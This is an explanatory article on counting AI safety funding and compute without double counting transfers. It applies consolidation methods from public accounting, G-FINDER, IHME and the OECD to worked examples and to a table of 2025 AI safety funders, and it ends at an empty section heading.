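# Measuring total compute and AI safety funding without counting transfers twice

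## Why adding up reported figures counts the same resource twice

Work on AI safety aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in large data centres, that companies use to build and run those systems. No public register shows how much money goes to AI safety each year, or how much compute exists and who has it. Analysts therefore add up the figures that individual organisations publish in grant databases, financial filings and statements about electrical power, and use estimates for organisations that publish nothing.

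Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents the research group's estimates of how much compute five leading developers use. It is intended for researchers, policymakers and anyone else tracking the strategic side of AI. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated table from a platform for public grant-making, is for people who seek grants, want to donate or hope to work for a funder. The size of the reported figures affects what such readers decide to do. For example, a donor who thinks AI safety has three times its actual funding may well give to something else.

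Organisations on such lists fund one another and rent chips from one another, so their figures can overlap. Clerkin (2025), in *3 pitfalls to avoid when analyzing the dollars going to your cause*, describes an everyday case from her work at Candid, which collects data on grants. A private foundation gives money to a community foundation, which gives the same money to a food pantry. Both gifts are real and belong in the database, but adding them counts the pantry's money twice. The same happens with compute when a cloud company counts the chips it owns and the developer that rents them counts them again.

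Organisations that receive money or compute and pass some of it on are intermediaries. They include regranting funds, cloud resellers and fiscal sponsors, which hold and administer money for projects that have no legal existence of their own. A transfer here is any payment or supply from one counted organisation to another. Official statisticians use the word more narrowly. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Flows, stock positions and accounting rules* (2015) defines a transfer as something handed over with nothing directly in return, such as a grant or a tax, and calls a purchase an "exchange". But a dollar paid to a contractor appears in two sets of accounts, just as a dollar given away does, so avoiding double counting requires the wider definition.

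Every total also has a perimeter, the stated set of organisations and activities it covers. The gross total is the sum of what every organisation inside the perimeter reports. The consolidated total is the gross total minus the transfers inside the perimeter. Government accountants have done this subtraction for decades, because ministries, funds and local councils often pay each other. *Consolidation of the General Government Sector* (O'Connor, Weisman and Wickens, 2004), a guidance note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes consolidation as presenting many units as though they were one, by adding up their figures and then removing whatever the units paid or owed one another.

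Finally, some totals are stocks, which are amounts at a date, and others are flows, which are amounts over a period. OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI gives as 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power, is a stock. The roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on compute during 2026 is a flow. An opening stock plus the period's net flow equals the closing stock, but adding stocks to flows is otherwise meaningless. Double counting arises in flows when the same dollar passes through several accounts during a year, and in stocks when two organisations list the same object on the same day.

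### One grant, four sets of accounts

Suppose a foundation draws 100 from its endowment and gives it to a regranter. The regranter keeps 10 for its own costs and passes 90 to a research institute. The institute spends 60 on its own staff and premises and pays 30 to a contractor, which spends it on the work. All four publish how much they paid out that year.

| Organisation | Spends itself | Pays to the next in line | Reported outlay |
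|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Regranter | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Institute | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Contractor | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Sum | 100 | 220 | 320 |

The gross total is 320. Subtracting the transfers (100 + 90 + 30 = 220) leaves a consolidated total of 100, which equals both what the foundation put in and what the organisations finally spent (10 + 60 + 30).

The general rule is:

consolidated total = sum of outlays − sum of transfers between members of the perimeter

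Let xᵢ be the outlay of organisation i, and let tᵢⱼ be what organisation i pays to organisation j. Then C = Σxᵢ − Σtᵢⱼ, where the first sum runs over every member of the perimeter and the second over every pair of members. The rule works because each organisation's outlay consists of payments to other members and spending outside the group, such as salaries, rent and purchases from outsiders. Subtracting the payments to members leaves only the spending outside the group.

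The longer the chain of transfers, the more the gross total overshoots. The contractor's 30 appears in four sets of accounts, the institute's 60 in three and the regranter's 10 in two, which adds up to the gross total of 320 (120 + 180 + 20). If the foundation had hired staff to do the same work in-house, the gross total would have been 100. O'Connor and colleagues make the same point about countries. A government that runs everything through one budget reports smaller unconsolidated figures than a government that does just as much through special funds fed from its budget. The effect also distorts trends, because a field that adds a layer of regranting funds will seem to grow in gross terms even if nobody does any more research.

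Correcting the total from 320 to 100 requires knowing who paid whom. The reported outlays alone are not enough, because four unrelated organisations that spent 100, 100, 90 and 30 of their own money would report the same figures, and their correct total would be 320.

Consolidation should leave the gap between payments and receipts unchanged, which provides a useful check on the arithmetic. Every internal payment is one member's outlay and another member's receipt, so removing it from both sides cannot change the balance. Before consolidation, the four organisations in the chain received 220 from one another and paid out 320, a gap of 100. Afterwards they received nothing and paid out 100, which is the same gap. O'Connor and colleagues treat a changed balance as a sign that the compiler has made an error.

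### What happens when the perimeter moves

Whether a payment counts as a transfer depends on which organisations are inside the perimeter. Every row below uses the same four organisations and the same payments.

| Inside the perimeter | Sum of outlays | Transfers inside | Consolidated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 320 | 220 | 100 |
| Foundation, regranter and institute | 290 | 190 | 100 |
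| Foundation and regranter | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Institute and contractor | 120 | 30 | 90 |
| Foundation, institute and contractor | 220 | 30 | 190 |

If the count leaves out the contractor, the institute's 30 becomes ordinary spending on an outside supplier instead of a transfer, and the total stays at 100. If the count includes only the institute and its contractor, the total is 90 because it excludes the regranter's own costs. That total correctly answers the narrower question of how much those two organizations spent.

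The 190 in the last row comes from an easy mistake. An analyst removes the regranter from the list because they consider it only an intermediary. The foundation's 100 now goes to an organisation outside the perimeter, so it stays in the total, and 90 of the same money is counted again as the institute's outlay, even though the analyst has applied the formula correctly. Leaving out an intermediary causes this double counting unless the payments into it are left out too.

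Consolidated subtotals do not necessarily add up to the consolidated total. The two grant-makers come to 100 and the two working organisations to 90, which makes 190, but all four consolidated together come to 100. The extra 90 is the regranter's payment to the institute. It runs between the two groups, so it cancels out only when all four are consolidated together. The Australian Bureau of Statistics sorts public bodies into a grid of seven levels of government by five sectors, and consolidates each cell separately instead of adding up the smaller ones. Anyone who publishes one total for foundations and another for research organisations should warn readers not to add them.

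### Faults that subtraction does not cure

Published totals contain other errors that superficially resemble double counting. Removing every transfer does not fix these errors, which need different corrections.

Contributors to a total may mean different things by "AI safety" or "AI compute". Manifund reports that Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, while Longview's own figure of over $75 million covers all its causes. Epoch AI counts the compute developers use for research and training together with what they use to serve customers, and it reports that OpenAI's 2025 capacity was split about evenly between the two. Counting only research and training would therefore roughly halve OpenAI's figure, though neither definition counts a chip twice.

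Adding pledges to grants can also count a dollar twice, once when a funder promises it and again when the funder pays it. Subtracting payments between organisations doesn't remove this duplication, because it occurs within a single funder's records. Clerkin notes that a pledge in Candid's database stays a pledge permanently, because pledges tend to be broad ("$5 million for education over the next decade") and grants narrow, which makes matching them virtually impossible. Candid's researchers analyse pledges separately or leave them out. The amount promised can also differ widely from the amount paid. Manifund cites a September 2026 news report that the OpenAI Foundation, across all its programmes, had announced $815 million in commitments, approved over $750 million in grant agreements and disbursed nearly $200 million. Any of these three figures could be mistaken for the amount the foundation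 gives.

Differences in timing can also cause double counting. A three-year grant of $25.6 million, such as the one the training organisation BlueDot Impact received in 2025, is a single entry in the funder's list for that year but about $8.5 million a year in BlueDot's accounts, if BlueDot spends it evenly. Even a one-year grant can fall into different years in different accounts. Suppose the foundation in the example pays its 100 in late December, and the regranter books the money in January and sends it down the chain over the following months. An analyst who identifies transfers from the payers' records gets a consolidated total of 0 for the first year and 100 for the second. Using the recipients' records gives 100 and then 0. Both methods give the correct total for the two years together. But an analyst who uses recipients' records for the first year and payers' records for the second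 gets 100 in each year, and so counts the same 100 twice. O'Connor and colleagues attribute many consolidation problems to differences in timing, and where one party has clear evidence of the date, they advise using it for the other party as well.

Incomplete years are worse, because they can create a false trend. In *Historical EA funding data*, Jacco (2025) charted grants from funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to give money where it does the most good. The 2025 records of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, seemed complete only through June, so Jacco doubled the half-year sum. A commenter pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million that year, $155 million more than the estimate. Jacco at first saw a steady decline in grants since 2022, but dropped that conclusion after adding more funders and updated figures.

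Counting a transfer twice can only raise a total, while a loose definition, a missing half-year or a late entry can raise or lower it, so the errors may partly cancel. A total may therefore look about right, or agree with someone else's, because grants counted more than once offset unpublished grants that were left out.

### When the gross figure is the right one

Gross figures are still valid on their own, and some questions need them. In the consolidated account of the four organisations, the regranter contributes 10. But someone applying to it for a grant needs to know that it pays out 90, and someone asking how much money would stall if it closed, or whether its staff can cope, needs the full 100 that passes through it. Manifund warns that some money may repeat between the rows of its table, but says the overlap should not change the overall picture much. The overlap does no harm to a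 reader looking for a funder to approach, who has no reason to add the rows.

Statisticians also keep gross figures for some purposes. O'Connor and colleagues accept that an analyst working out a country's ratio of tax to national income may want gross taxes, including those that one public body pays another. National accounts generally do not consolidate at all, and the IMF's *Flows, stocks and accounting rules*, a draft chapter for the new edition of the international standard, advises against it. National accounts remove duplication later, in calculating gross domestic product, by taking the value of what producers make and subtracting the inputs they buy from one another. The "spends itself" column above similarly leaves out what each organisation hands on.

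*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026), a memo from the donor organisation Giving What We Can, sorts more than 70 organisations that evaluate charities or raise funds for them by "money moved". It reports that in 2025 one of them moved over $1 billion for the first time and about a dozen moved over $10 million. These gross figures are a sound measure of how much each organisation handles, but adding them up would count some donations twice, because many national fundraising groups send their donors' money through GiveWell, which also counts it as money moved.

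## Counting a grant once: at the source, at the intermediary or at the final spender

An analyst who consolidates by subtraction needs a record of every transfer inside the perimeter, and these records are usually incomplete. Analysts commonly avoid this problem by picking one point in the chain and counting money only as it passes that point. They can count it when it leaves the original funder (a source-based count), when it enters or leaves an intermediary, or when the organisation doing the work spends it (a final-spender count). Statisticians in global health and science policy have used all of these methods for years and have documented how they handle difficult cases.

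### Counting at the entrance or exit of an intermediary

Policy Cures Research runs G-FINDER, a survey of funding for research and development on neglected diseases. Most of the money goes straight from funders to the organisations that develop drugs, vaccines and other products. A significant part goes through intermediaries, especially product development partnerships, non-profits that collect money from funders and direct it to a range of projects. Policy Cures Research's *Funding flows* uses "inward" funding for what a funder pays to an intermediary and "onward" funding for what the intermediary pays to developers.

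Users of the data can choose between two totals. Both include S, the money that goes straight to developers, together with what developers spend from their own pockets. The "direct" total adds inward funding, I, and leaves out onward funding, O. The "indirect" total, which Policy Cures Research introduced in mid-2022, does the opposite:

direct total = S + I

indirect total = S + O

Suppose S is 300, funders pay 100 to intermediaries, and the intermediaries pay 80 of that to developers. The direct total is 400 (300 + 100), and the indirect total is 380 (300 + 80). An analyst who added all three amounts would get 480 and count the 80 twice.

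The two totals differ by I − O, which is 20 here. Policy Cures Research says they "differ substantially" in the real data. The gap includes money that intermediaries spend on themselves, money they have received but not yet paid out, and possibly money paid to recipients that the survey doesn't cover, none of which is an error. In a year when intermediaries draw down their reserves, O can exceed I, making the indirect total higher.

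Missing reports are an error, though. Some intermediaries report few or none of their onward grants to the survey, which lowers the indirect total but not the direct one. If the intermediaries in the example reported only 50 of their 80, the indirect total would fall to 350, and readers couldn't tell how much of the gap of 50 between the two totals was overheads.

G-FINDER uses the direct total by default, which shows most clearly who supports the intermediaries. The indirect total better shows who ends up with the money, including developers in poorer countries. Both totals depend on classifying organisations as intermediaries or developers, and some organisations are partly both. If a compiler misclassified the intermediaries as developers, the 100 they received and the 80 they granted would both count as direct support for development, and the total would be 480 again.

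### Counting at the last agency on the way

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) estimates how much aid goes to health in low- and middle-income countries. Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) reports IHME's preliminary figure for 2025 as $39.1 billion, down by more than a fifth from 2024. Much of this money changes hands several times. For example, a government may fund a United Nations agency, which pays a charity to run clinics.

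The procedure in IHME's *Standalone Methods Annex Financing Global Health 2023* (2024) runs roughly as follows:

1. Staff track each flow by its source (the original donor), its channel (the agency responsible for getting the money to the recipient country) and its recipient.
2. They collect each channel's health spending from project databases, annual reports, financial statements and tax forms.
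3. They look for payments from one tracked channel to another. If the payer's records name the agency it paid, they tag the payment and drop it from the payer's figure.
4. If the payer's records lack that detail, they find the payment in the receiving agency's income statement and flag the same amount in the payer's figure.
5. For charities, they take the names of the organisations whose spending they already track and search for them in an aid-project database kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. They treat the matches as double counting.
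6. They add up what is left.

Suppose a government gives 100 to a UN agency, which spends 30 on its own health programmes and gives 70 to a charity. The three report outlays of 100, 100 and 70, or 270 in all. IHME's method subtracts the 100 that the government passed on and the 70 that the UN agency passed on, which leaves 30 under the agency and 70 under the charity, or 100 in all. The government is still recorded as the source of the whole 100, so a single data set can show the money by donor or by channel and reach the same total, whereas G-FINDER's two views give different totals.

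Staff remove a payment only if they also track the organisation that received it. The annex covers only charities based in the United States and international ones that receive US government support, because comparable audited accounts are not available for others. A payment to any other charity stays in the payer's figure as ordinary spending.

A payment can also be counted twice because it appears in two databases. The OECD's project data now include grants by the Gates Foundation and the Global Fund, a large funder of work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. IHME also collects those organisations' own records, so it ignores the OECD's copies. As with pledges, subtracting transfers would not have removed the duplicates.

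The text search is probably the weakest step. It can miss a charity that appears under another name and so count the money twice. It can also catch a project that mentions a charity but pays most of the money to someone else, and so remove too much. Recent years are harder still because many agencies publish their detailed records late, so analysts have had the least chance to find overlaps in the newest figures, which tend to get the most attention. For example, IHME estimated Australia's 2023 health aid by multiplying the government's budget for it by the share of such budgets that was actually paid out in earlier years. An older edition, IHME's *Methods Annex*, warns that preliminary estimates of this sort may contain some double counting because data on transfers between channels are missing.

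### Counting where the work happens

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) is the international rulebook for statistics on R&D. It sorts an organisation's R&D money in two ways. Work is intramural if the organisation does it itself, and extramural if it pays someone else to do it. Funds are internal if they come from money under the organisation's own control, such as sales or an endowment, and external if another organisation supplied them for R&D. Here is the earlier chain of foundation, regranter, institute and contractor, sorted by both tests:

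| | Work inside the organisation | Work by others |
|---|---|---|
| Internal funds | None | Foundation 100 |
| External funds | Institute 60, contractor 30 | Regranter 90, institute 30 |

A country's headline figure, gross domestic expenditure on R&D (GERD), is the sum of all intramural spending, whoever paid for it. This is the first column of the grid, which totals 90. A funder-based total counts what each organisation spends from its own money, on its own work or other people's. This is the top row, which totals 100. The bottom right cell holds money that organisations received and passed on, and it belongs in neither total. The OECD suggests asking about such money explicitly in surveys so that statisticians can exclude it.

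This scheme is practical because each organisation answers questions only about its own accounts, so nobody has to match one organisation's payments to another's receipts. But every organisation has to answer the questions in the same way.

For most purposes the OECD strongly recommends the performer-based total, its term for a final-spender count. The organisation doing the research knows whether the money was spent on research, in which year, and who provided it. A funder knows what it intended to pay for, but is unlikely to know how much of the grant went to subcontractors.

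The performer can be hard to identify, because the last organisation to receive money has not necessarily done the research. The OECD gives the example of a drug company that hires a research firm to run a clinical trial. The firm pays several hospitals to recruit and test patients, then analyses the results itself. The research firm reports the whole cost of the trial as its own intramural R&D, including what it paid the hospitals, and the hospitals report none of it. If the firm had instead commissioned a separate research project and left the contractor to run it, the contractor would report the cost.

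In the four-organisation chain, the institute and its contractor should report 60 and 30 if the contractor ran its own project, or 90 and 0 if it carried out tasks for the institute's project. Both add up to 90. But if each believes the work was its own, they report 90 and 30, for a total of 120, and if each believes it was the other's, they report 60 and 0. The same contract can produce a total a third too high or a third too low, even if neither party makes a bookkeeping mistake.

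### Taking the transfer off the recipient

Government statisticians also need a funder-based figure, because performers' reports arrive late and performers can't always say which policy their money was meant to serve. The OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), the manual's chapter on such figures, describes how statisticians go through the budget and estimate how much of each item is for R&D. This is quicker, but the budget for an institute can include money the institute expects to earn from somebody else.

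The OECD avoids double counting through the net principle, which excludes any budgeted amount that income from outside the budget will cover. Its example is a government research institute with a gross budget of 10 million, of which 3 million is for contract research that outside customers pay for. Only 7 million counts as government funding, because the other 3 million is already in the customers' budgets.

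If a company is the customer, the source-based account records 7 million from government and 3 million from business. Entering the institute's gross budget of 10 million alongside the company's 3 million would give 13 million for work that costs 10 million. A performer-based count also gives 10 million, because the institute reports everything it spends on research and the company leaves out its 3 million, since the institute did the work.

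A source-based count avoids double counting by subtracting each transfer from the recipient's figure, while a final-spender count subtracts it from the payer's. Doing both leaves the transfer out of the total. If the institute reports 7 million net and the company leaves out its 3 million as extramural, the total of 7 million omits the contract. The contract is also missed if the institute reports net and the company isn't in the survey. Net reporting is safe for measuring what government pays, but a total for all research must also include what the customer pays.

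Public money also passes through intermediaries. The OECD tells compilers to exclude central government allocations from regional budget figures if the central figure already includes them. It also notes that a budget may list only the agency that distributes research grants, so compilers need the agency's own accounts to see how the money is finally used.

### Money held over the year end

Even with perfect records, a source-based count and a final-spender count can differ in any single year. Suppose a funder sets up a regranting fund and pays it 120 in the first year, 60 in the second and nothing in the third. The fund spends 6 a year on its own costs and passes the rest to research institutes, which take time to hire people and spend the money.

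| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder pays regranter (source-based count) | 120 | 60 | 0 | 180 |
| Regranter pays institutes (onward funding) | 60 | 60 | 42 | 162 |
| Regranter's own costs | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Institutes spend on research | 30 | 70 | 62 | 162 |
| Final-spender count, including regranter's costs | 36 | 76 | 68 | 180 |
| Unspent at the end of the year | 84 | 68 | 0 | |

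Counting at the source and counting at the final spender both avoid double counting, and both give a total of 180 over three years. In the first year, the source-based figure is more than three times the final-spender figure. In the second year, the source-based figure halves while the final-spender figure more than doubles. Onward funding is 60 in both years, so it shows neither change. The source-based series is more useful for checking whether donors are losing interest, and the final-spender series for checking whether more research is going on.

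The source-based count minus the final-spender count equals the change in unspent money. In the first year this is 120 − 36 = 84, all of which is still in the accounts of the regranter and the institutes. In the second year it is 60 − 76 = −16, so unspent money falls from 84 to 68. Using the source-based count for year 1 and the final-spender count for years 2 and 3 gives a three-year total of 264, because the 84 held over from year 1 is counted twice.

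The OECD assigns external funds to the period in which the performer uses them, regardless of when the money arrived. Funder-based reports may differ because they can include money that a funder has committed but not yet paid. Government budget figures vary too, since some countries report outlays and others report the amounts that parliament authorised. The OECD asks only that each country use one concept consistently.

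IHME estimates payments from commitments for donors whose older payment records are poor. It calculates what share of the promised money the donor usually paid in each year of its completed projects, up to the sixth, and applies those shares to other projects of the same length. It also scales the result down, because donors typically don't pay everything they promise. This gives a plausible series for a large donor with many projects, but it would work less well for a field with a few very large grants, where one unusual payment schedule could distort the total for a whole year.

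### Overheads

The regranter did spend the 18 in the table on people, but it is debatable whether that is spending on research. The OECD does not count raising, managing and distributing money for research grants as R&D when a ministry, foundation or charity does it. A performer-based total on OECD rules would therefore be 162 over the three years, against a source-based 180, and the difference would not disappear over time.

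Each additional intermediary widens the gap between the source-based count and the research total. If 100 passes through two regranters and each keeps a tenth of what it receives, the source-based count is 100 but only 81 reaches the researchers, because the regranters spend 19 on grant-making. The OECD does include a research institute's own administration in the total, counting a fair share of the offices, insurance and support services that its research needs. An organisation that both does research and funds it elsewhere may also include the cost of preparing and monitoring outside research contracts. A grant officer's salary can therefore count towards the total at a research institute but not at a foundation.

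Budget figures should in principle exclude the cost of running grant programmes, but the OECD accepts that this cost is hard to separate when drawing up a budget, and asks countries to report an estimate where they can. A funder's figure also includes any profit in the price of a research contract, whereas the performer reports its costs. If a contractor charges 30 for work that costs it 26, the two totals differ by 4 even though both parties have reported the contract correctly.

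IHME counts aid agencies' administrative costs as part of health aid. The payment records of agencies that make grants and loans cover only money sent out, so IHME estimates the cost of their staff time and programme management separately and adds it. When it combines aid with countries' own health spending to get total health spending, it subtracts the agencies' administrative costs. Both choices are sensible, because running an aid agency is part of what donors give but is not health care. A total for AI safety needs a similar decision about grant-makers' salaries, and the decision should be the same for every organisation.

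### Onward grants that nobody reports

Missing records can make the total too low under one method and too high under another. Suppose an intermediary receives 100, spends 20 itself and passes 80 to a charity, but publishes no list of its grants. A source-based count is unaffected, because the 100 is in the funder's records. G-FINDER's indirect total omits the 80, because the intermediary's report was the only evidence of it. Under IHME's method, if the analysts track the charity but can't identify the payment, they count both the intermediary's full 100 and the charity's 80, for a total of 180.

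The charity's accounts may still solve the problem, because they may list the sources of its income. This is why IHME checks recipients' records when funders don't report a payment. A count that can use records from both the funder and the recipient is much more reliable than one that depends on a single survey answer.

Performer-based counts don't need the intermediary's records, but they can miss money that funders pay directly to individuals, for instance through a fellowship that a researcher can take to any institution. The host institution never handles the stipend, so it doesn't report the money. The OECD tells countries not to make up a figure for the host, but they may fill the gap with data from funders if they check that the host hasn't already reported the same money. This gap could matter quite a lot in a small field with many fellowships.

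### Core funding with no earmark

Many grants give an organisation general support and let it decide how to spend the money. Suppose a donor gives 50 to a policy institute without expecting it to do research, and the institute spends 20 of that on research. A performer-based count includes the 20, but under the OECD's rules the institute is the source, because a gift that the donor did not intend for research becomes the recipient's internal money.

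Governments leave their general contributions to international organisations out of their R&D budgets unless a defined part is for R&D, according to the OECD. So the funder-based figure can be 0 while the performer-based figure is 20, and both are correct under their own rules. Entering the whole 50 as research funding would overstate it by 30. If the donor estimates that 20 of its gift went to research and the institute lists the same 20 as internal funds, a table of funding sources will count it twice and show 40.

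A final-spender count works best for such grants, because staff at the institute can work out what the money was spent on. Even then, the result may be an estimate. For the years before 2001, for example, IHME had to estimate what fraction of spending by UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, was for health.

When a fund pools money from several donors, there is no fact about whose money a project got. If the fund receives 60 from one donor and 40 from another, and grants 50 to a project, an analyst can split the 50 in proportion, as 30 and 20, or name the fund as the source. The OECD accepts the second option for intermediaries that pool money from several sources, though it prefers that statisticians try to trace the original sources. The choice changes the donors' shares but not the total, as long as the analyst doesn't credit the same 50 to both the fund and the donors.

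### Payments that cross the edge of the count

National research statistics use two totals to handle money that crosses a border. GERD covers research done in a country, including work that foreigners pay for. Gross national expenditure on R&D (GNERD) covers research that a country's institutions pay for, including work done abroad. Suppose there are only two countries, A and B. Funders in A spend 70 on research at home and 30 on research in B. Funders in B spend 50 at home and 20 in A.

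| | Country A | Country B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GERD (where the work happens) | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| GNERD (who pays) | 100 | 70 | 170 |

Either row gives the right world total. Adding A's GERD to B's GNERD gives 160, a slight undercount that results from two larger errors. It double-counts the 20 of research that B funds in A and omits the 30 that A funds in B. Adding A's GNERD to B's GERD gives 180.

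Limiting a count to one subject creates the same problem when an intermediary also funds other work. If a funder gives 100 to a regranter that passes 60 to projects on the subject and 40 to other causes, the source-based count is 100 until someone finds out about the 40. A final-spender count limited to the subject is 60 from the start. It also includes projects supported by funders nobody had thought to list. Final-spender counts therefore usually work better for a narrow subject, while source-based counts suit a field with a few well-known funders who publish all their grants.

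### Choosing a rule

The OECD advises countries to publish the difference between their funder-based and performer-based totals, with the causes where they know them, and points out that a difference isn't necessarily a sign of bad measurement. The causes fit into a short sum:

source-based total − final-spender total = growth in unspent money + overheads left out + money that leaves the perimeter + spending nobody reports − spending paid for by funders outside the count

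For the regranting fund in its first year, using the stricter total that covers only research, the gap is 120 − 30 = 90. Unspent money accounts for 84 of that and the regranter's costs for 6. In the second year the gap is 60 − 70 = −10, because unspent money fell by 16 and the regranter's costs were 6. An analyst who has both totals can use this calculation to look for missing records, because any part of the gap that these items don't explain has to come from a price difference, a disagreement over definitions or a mistake.

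If a report gives only one total, where to count a grant depends on the question the total is meant to answer. The middle row of the table needs the most care, because money can pass through several allocators. IHME's method credits the last allocator it tracks, so an earlier agency that chose where to send the money may show little or nothing under its own name.

| Question | When to count the money | Established example | Main weakness |
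|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | When it leaves the original funder | G-FINDER's direct total; the OECD's net principle for government budgets | Includes money that nobody has spent yet, and often the overheads of intermediaries |
| Who allocates? | When an intermediary pays it out | G-FINDER's indirect total; IHME's figures by channel | Depends on intermediaries or their recipients reporting the payments |
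| Who does the work? | When the organisation doing the work spends it | The OECD's performer-based total | Arrives late, and can lose track of the original funder |

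## Totalling AI safety funding from overlapping funders

AI safety funders publish enough for a rough total, but not enough to apply one counting rule throughout. The most convenient starting point is the table in Manifund's bulletin, which lists donations in 2025 and expected donations in 2026 in separate columns. The 2025 column adds up to $566 million in the edition of 1 November 2026. In an edition from the summer, it added up to between $541 million and $554 million, depending on whether the figures for two small funds belonged to 2025 or 2026.

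| Funder | 2025, $ million | What the figure measures | Rows that may contain the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | Grants in a public database | BlueDot, and any other fund it supports |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | Money it directed for donors | Any donor it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | Grants it recommended | Any fund it supports |
| Macroscopic | 30 | A second-hand figure | None known |
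| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | Manifund's estimate | Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | Awards it announced | None known |
| Manifund | 6 | Donations through its platform | AISTOF |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | 1.2 | Grants in a public database | Its institutional donors |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | Its own grants, too small to show | Coefficient Giving |
| Sum | 566 | | |

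### What the figures measure

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, makes grants mainly with money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its $409 million is the sum of two public lists, with $324.3 million from its AI fund and $85.0 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. These lists keep changing, apparently because staff re-date or reclassify grants as well as adding new ones. In the second half of September 2026, the general fund's figure for 2025 fell by about $12 million, which is more than the whole row for Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

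SFF organises rounds in which evaluators recommend grants and a donor pays for them. In 2025 the donor was the investor Jaan Tallinn, and SFF recommended $34.33 million in 88 grants. About $29 million of that was for AI, according to one classification of the recipients. A recommendation can change before anyone pays it. SFF cut the total for its main 2026 round by about $1.4 million within two weeks of announcing it, and it publicly withdrew one recommendation.

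The figure for AISTOF, a pooled fund run by the former portfolio manager JueYan Zhang, is the least reliable. The fund publishes no yearly totals. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* reports more than $30 million raised and more than 150 grants committed. Trace, Manifund's database of grants, attributes $47 million in lifetime giving to AISTOF but itemises just 9% of it. The money raised is also a poor estimate of the money paid out. An older profile, Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*, lists more than $10 million raised and more than $7 million disbursed.

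The $6 million in Manifund's row covers the calendar year. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* reports that regrantors, experts with budgets to give away, deployed $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget in "2025", but that grant-making cycle runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. One of its largest grants dates from February 2026. Subtracting the $2.0 million from the $6 million therefore would not give Manifund's other donations for the year. The programme's size also depends on whether one counts money raised, budgeted or deployed, since Manifund (2025) had raised $2.25 million for the regrantors when it announced them.

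### The overlaps in the 2025 column

Manifund cites Coefficient's support for BlueDot and AISTOF's grants through Manifund as examples of money that may be counted in more than one row. Coefficient granted BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, but BlueDot made only 17 grants that year, totalling $9,516, so almost nothing could have been counted twice.

AISTOF gave $1.75 million through its Manifund account in 2025. This money is counted twice, in Manifund's $6 million and in AISTOF's $15 million, if the AISTOF estimate covers all its giving. The account's running total supports the $1.75 million figure. Adding the $2.77 million that AISTOF gave through the platform in 2026 up to 1 November makes $4.52 million, just under the $4.60 million that Manifund shows since 2024. Subtracting the $1.75 million leaves a total of $564 million.

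The other overlaps are harder to find, because nobody has published a full list of payments between these funders. Their size is still limited, since an intermediary's row cannot repeat more than the intermediary paid out. Four rows belong wholly or mainly to organisations that handle other people's money: Longview, AISTOF, Manifund and the LTFF. These rows total $82 million. If all of it came from the remaining funders and was already in their rows, the consolidated total would be $484 million.

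The total is therefore between $484 million and $564 million, provided that the figures for Coefficient, SFF, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences don't count any of the same money. Most of that range comes from Longview's $60 million. Without it, the largest possible overlap is $22 million, or 4% of the column, and the actual overlap is probably much lower because AISTOF and Manifund both collect money from donors who have no row of their own.

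Manifund claims that repeated money barely changes the overall picture. This is right for the only measurable overlap, $1.75 million, which is 0.3% of the column total. It is also right for the ranking of funders. Coefficient supplies 72% of the gross total and would supply 85% of the lowest consolidated total, so double counting makes the field look slightly less dependent on Coefficient than it is. Whether the claim holds for the total depends on who Longview's donors are, since an overlap of 15% would be too large to ignore.

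Some people work for or advise several of the funders listed, which can make the overlap in funding look larger than it is. Zhang runs AISTOF, sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences and can approve early grants for SFF. Aidan O'Gara made grants at Longview while also holding a regranting budget at Manifund, but the Manifund budget was separate money, so counting both is correct.

### Money missing from the table

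Omissions are probably a bigger source of error than the known overlap. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025, four times the amount that AISTOF and Manifund both count. Manifund mentions these grants below the table but doesn't give them a row. It also leaves out the AI Safety Fund, worth over $10 million, whose awards appear in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum, an industry body, distributed most of the money in 2024 and 2025.

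A dash in the table means a figure is missing, not that it is zero. Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, has no figure for 2025, although it raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Some of that money may belong in the 2025 column. A commenter on Jacco's data raised the broader problem that many kinds of grant-makers support a movement's charities without appearing on anyone's list of its funders.

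Recipients' announcements are useful for checking whether the funders' lists are complete, but only after each commitment is matched to a grant. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the research organisation FAR.AI obtained more than $30 million of commitments in 2025, chiefly from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and other institutions. Adding that sum to the table would count much of it twice.

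Manifund has to deal with this on a larger scale in Trace, which it compiles from funders' lists, recipients' disclosures and tax filings. By November 2026, Trace covered $3.5 billion of AI safety funding in more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders. Its sources include both SFF's grants and Tallinn's own list of donations, and both the Future of Life Institute's website and its tax returns. Each pair describes some of the same payments, so the records need matching before anyone adds them. The $3.5 billion also covers many years, so it cannot replace the annual column.

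### Four sizes for the largest funder

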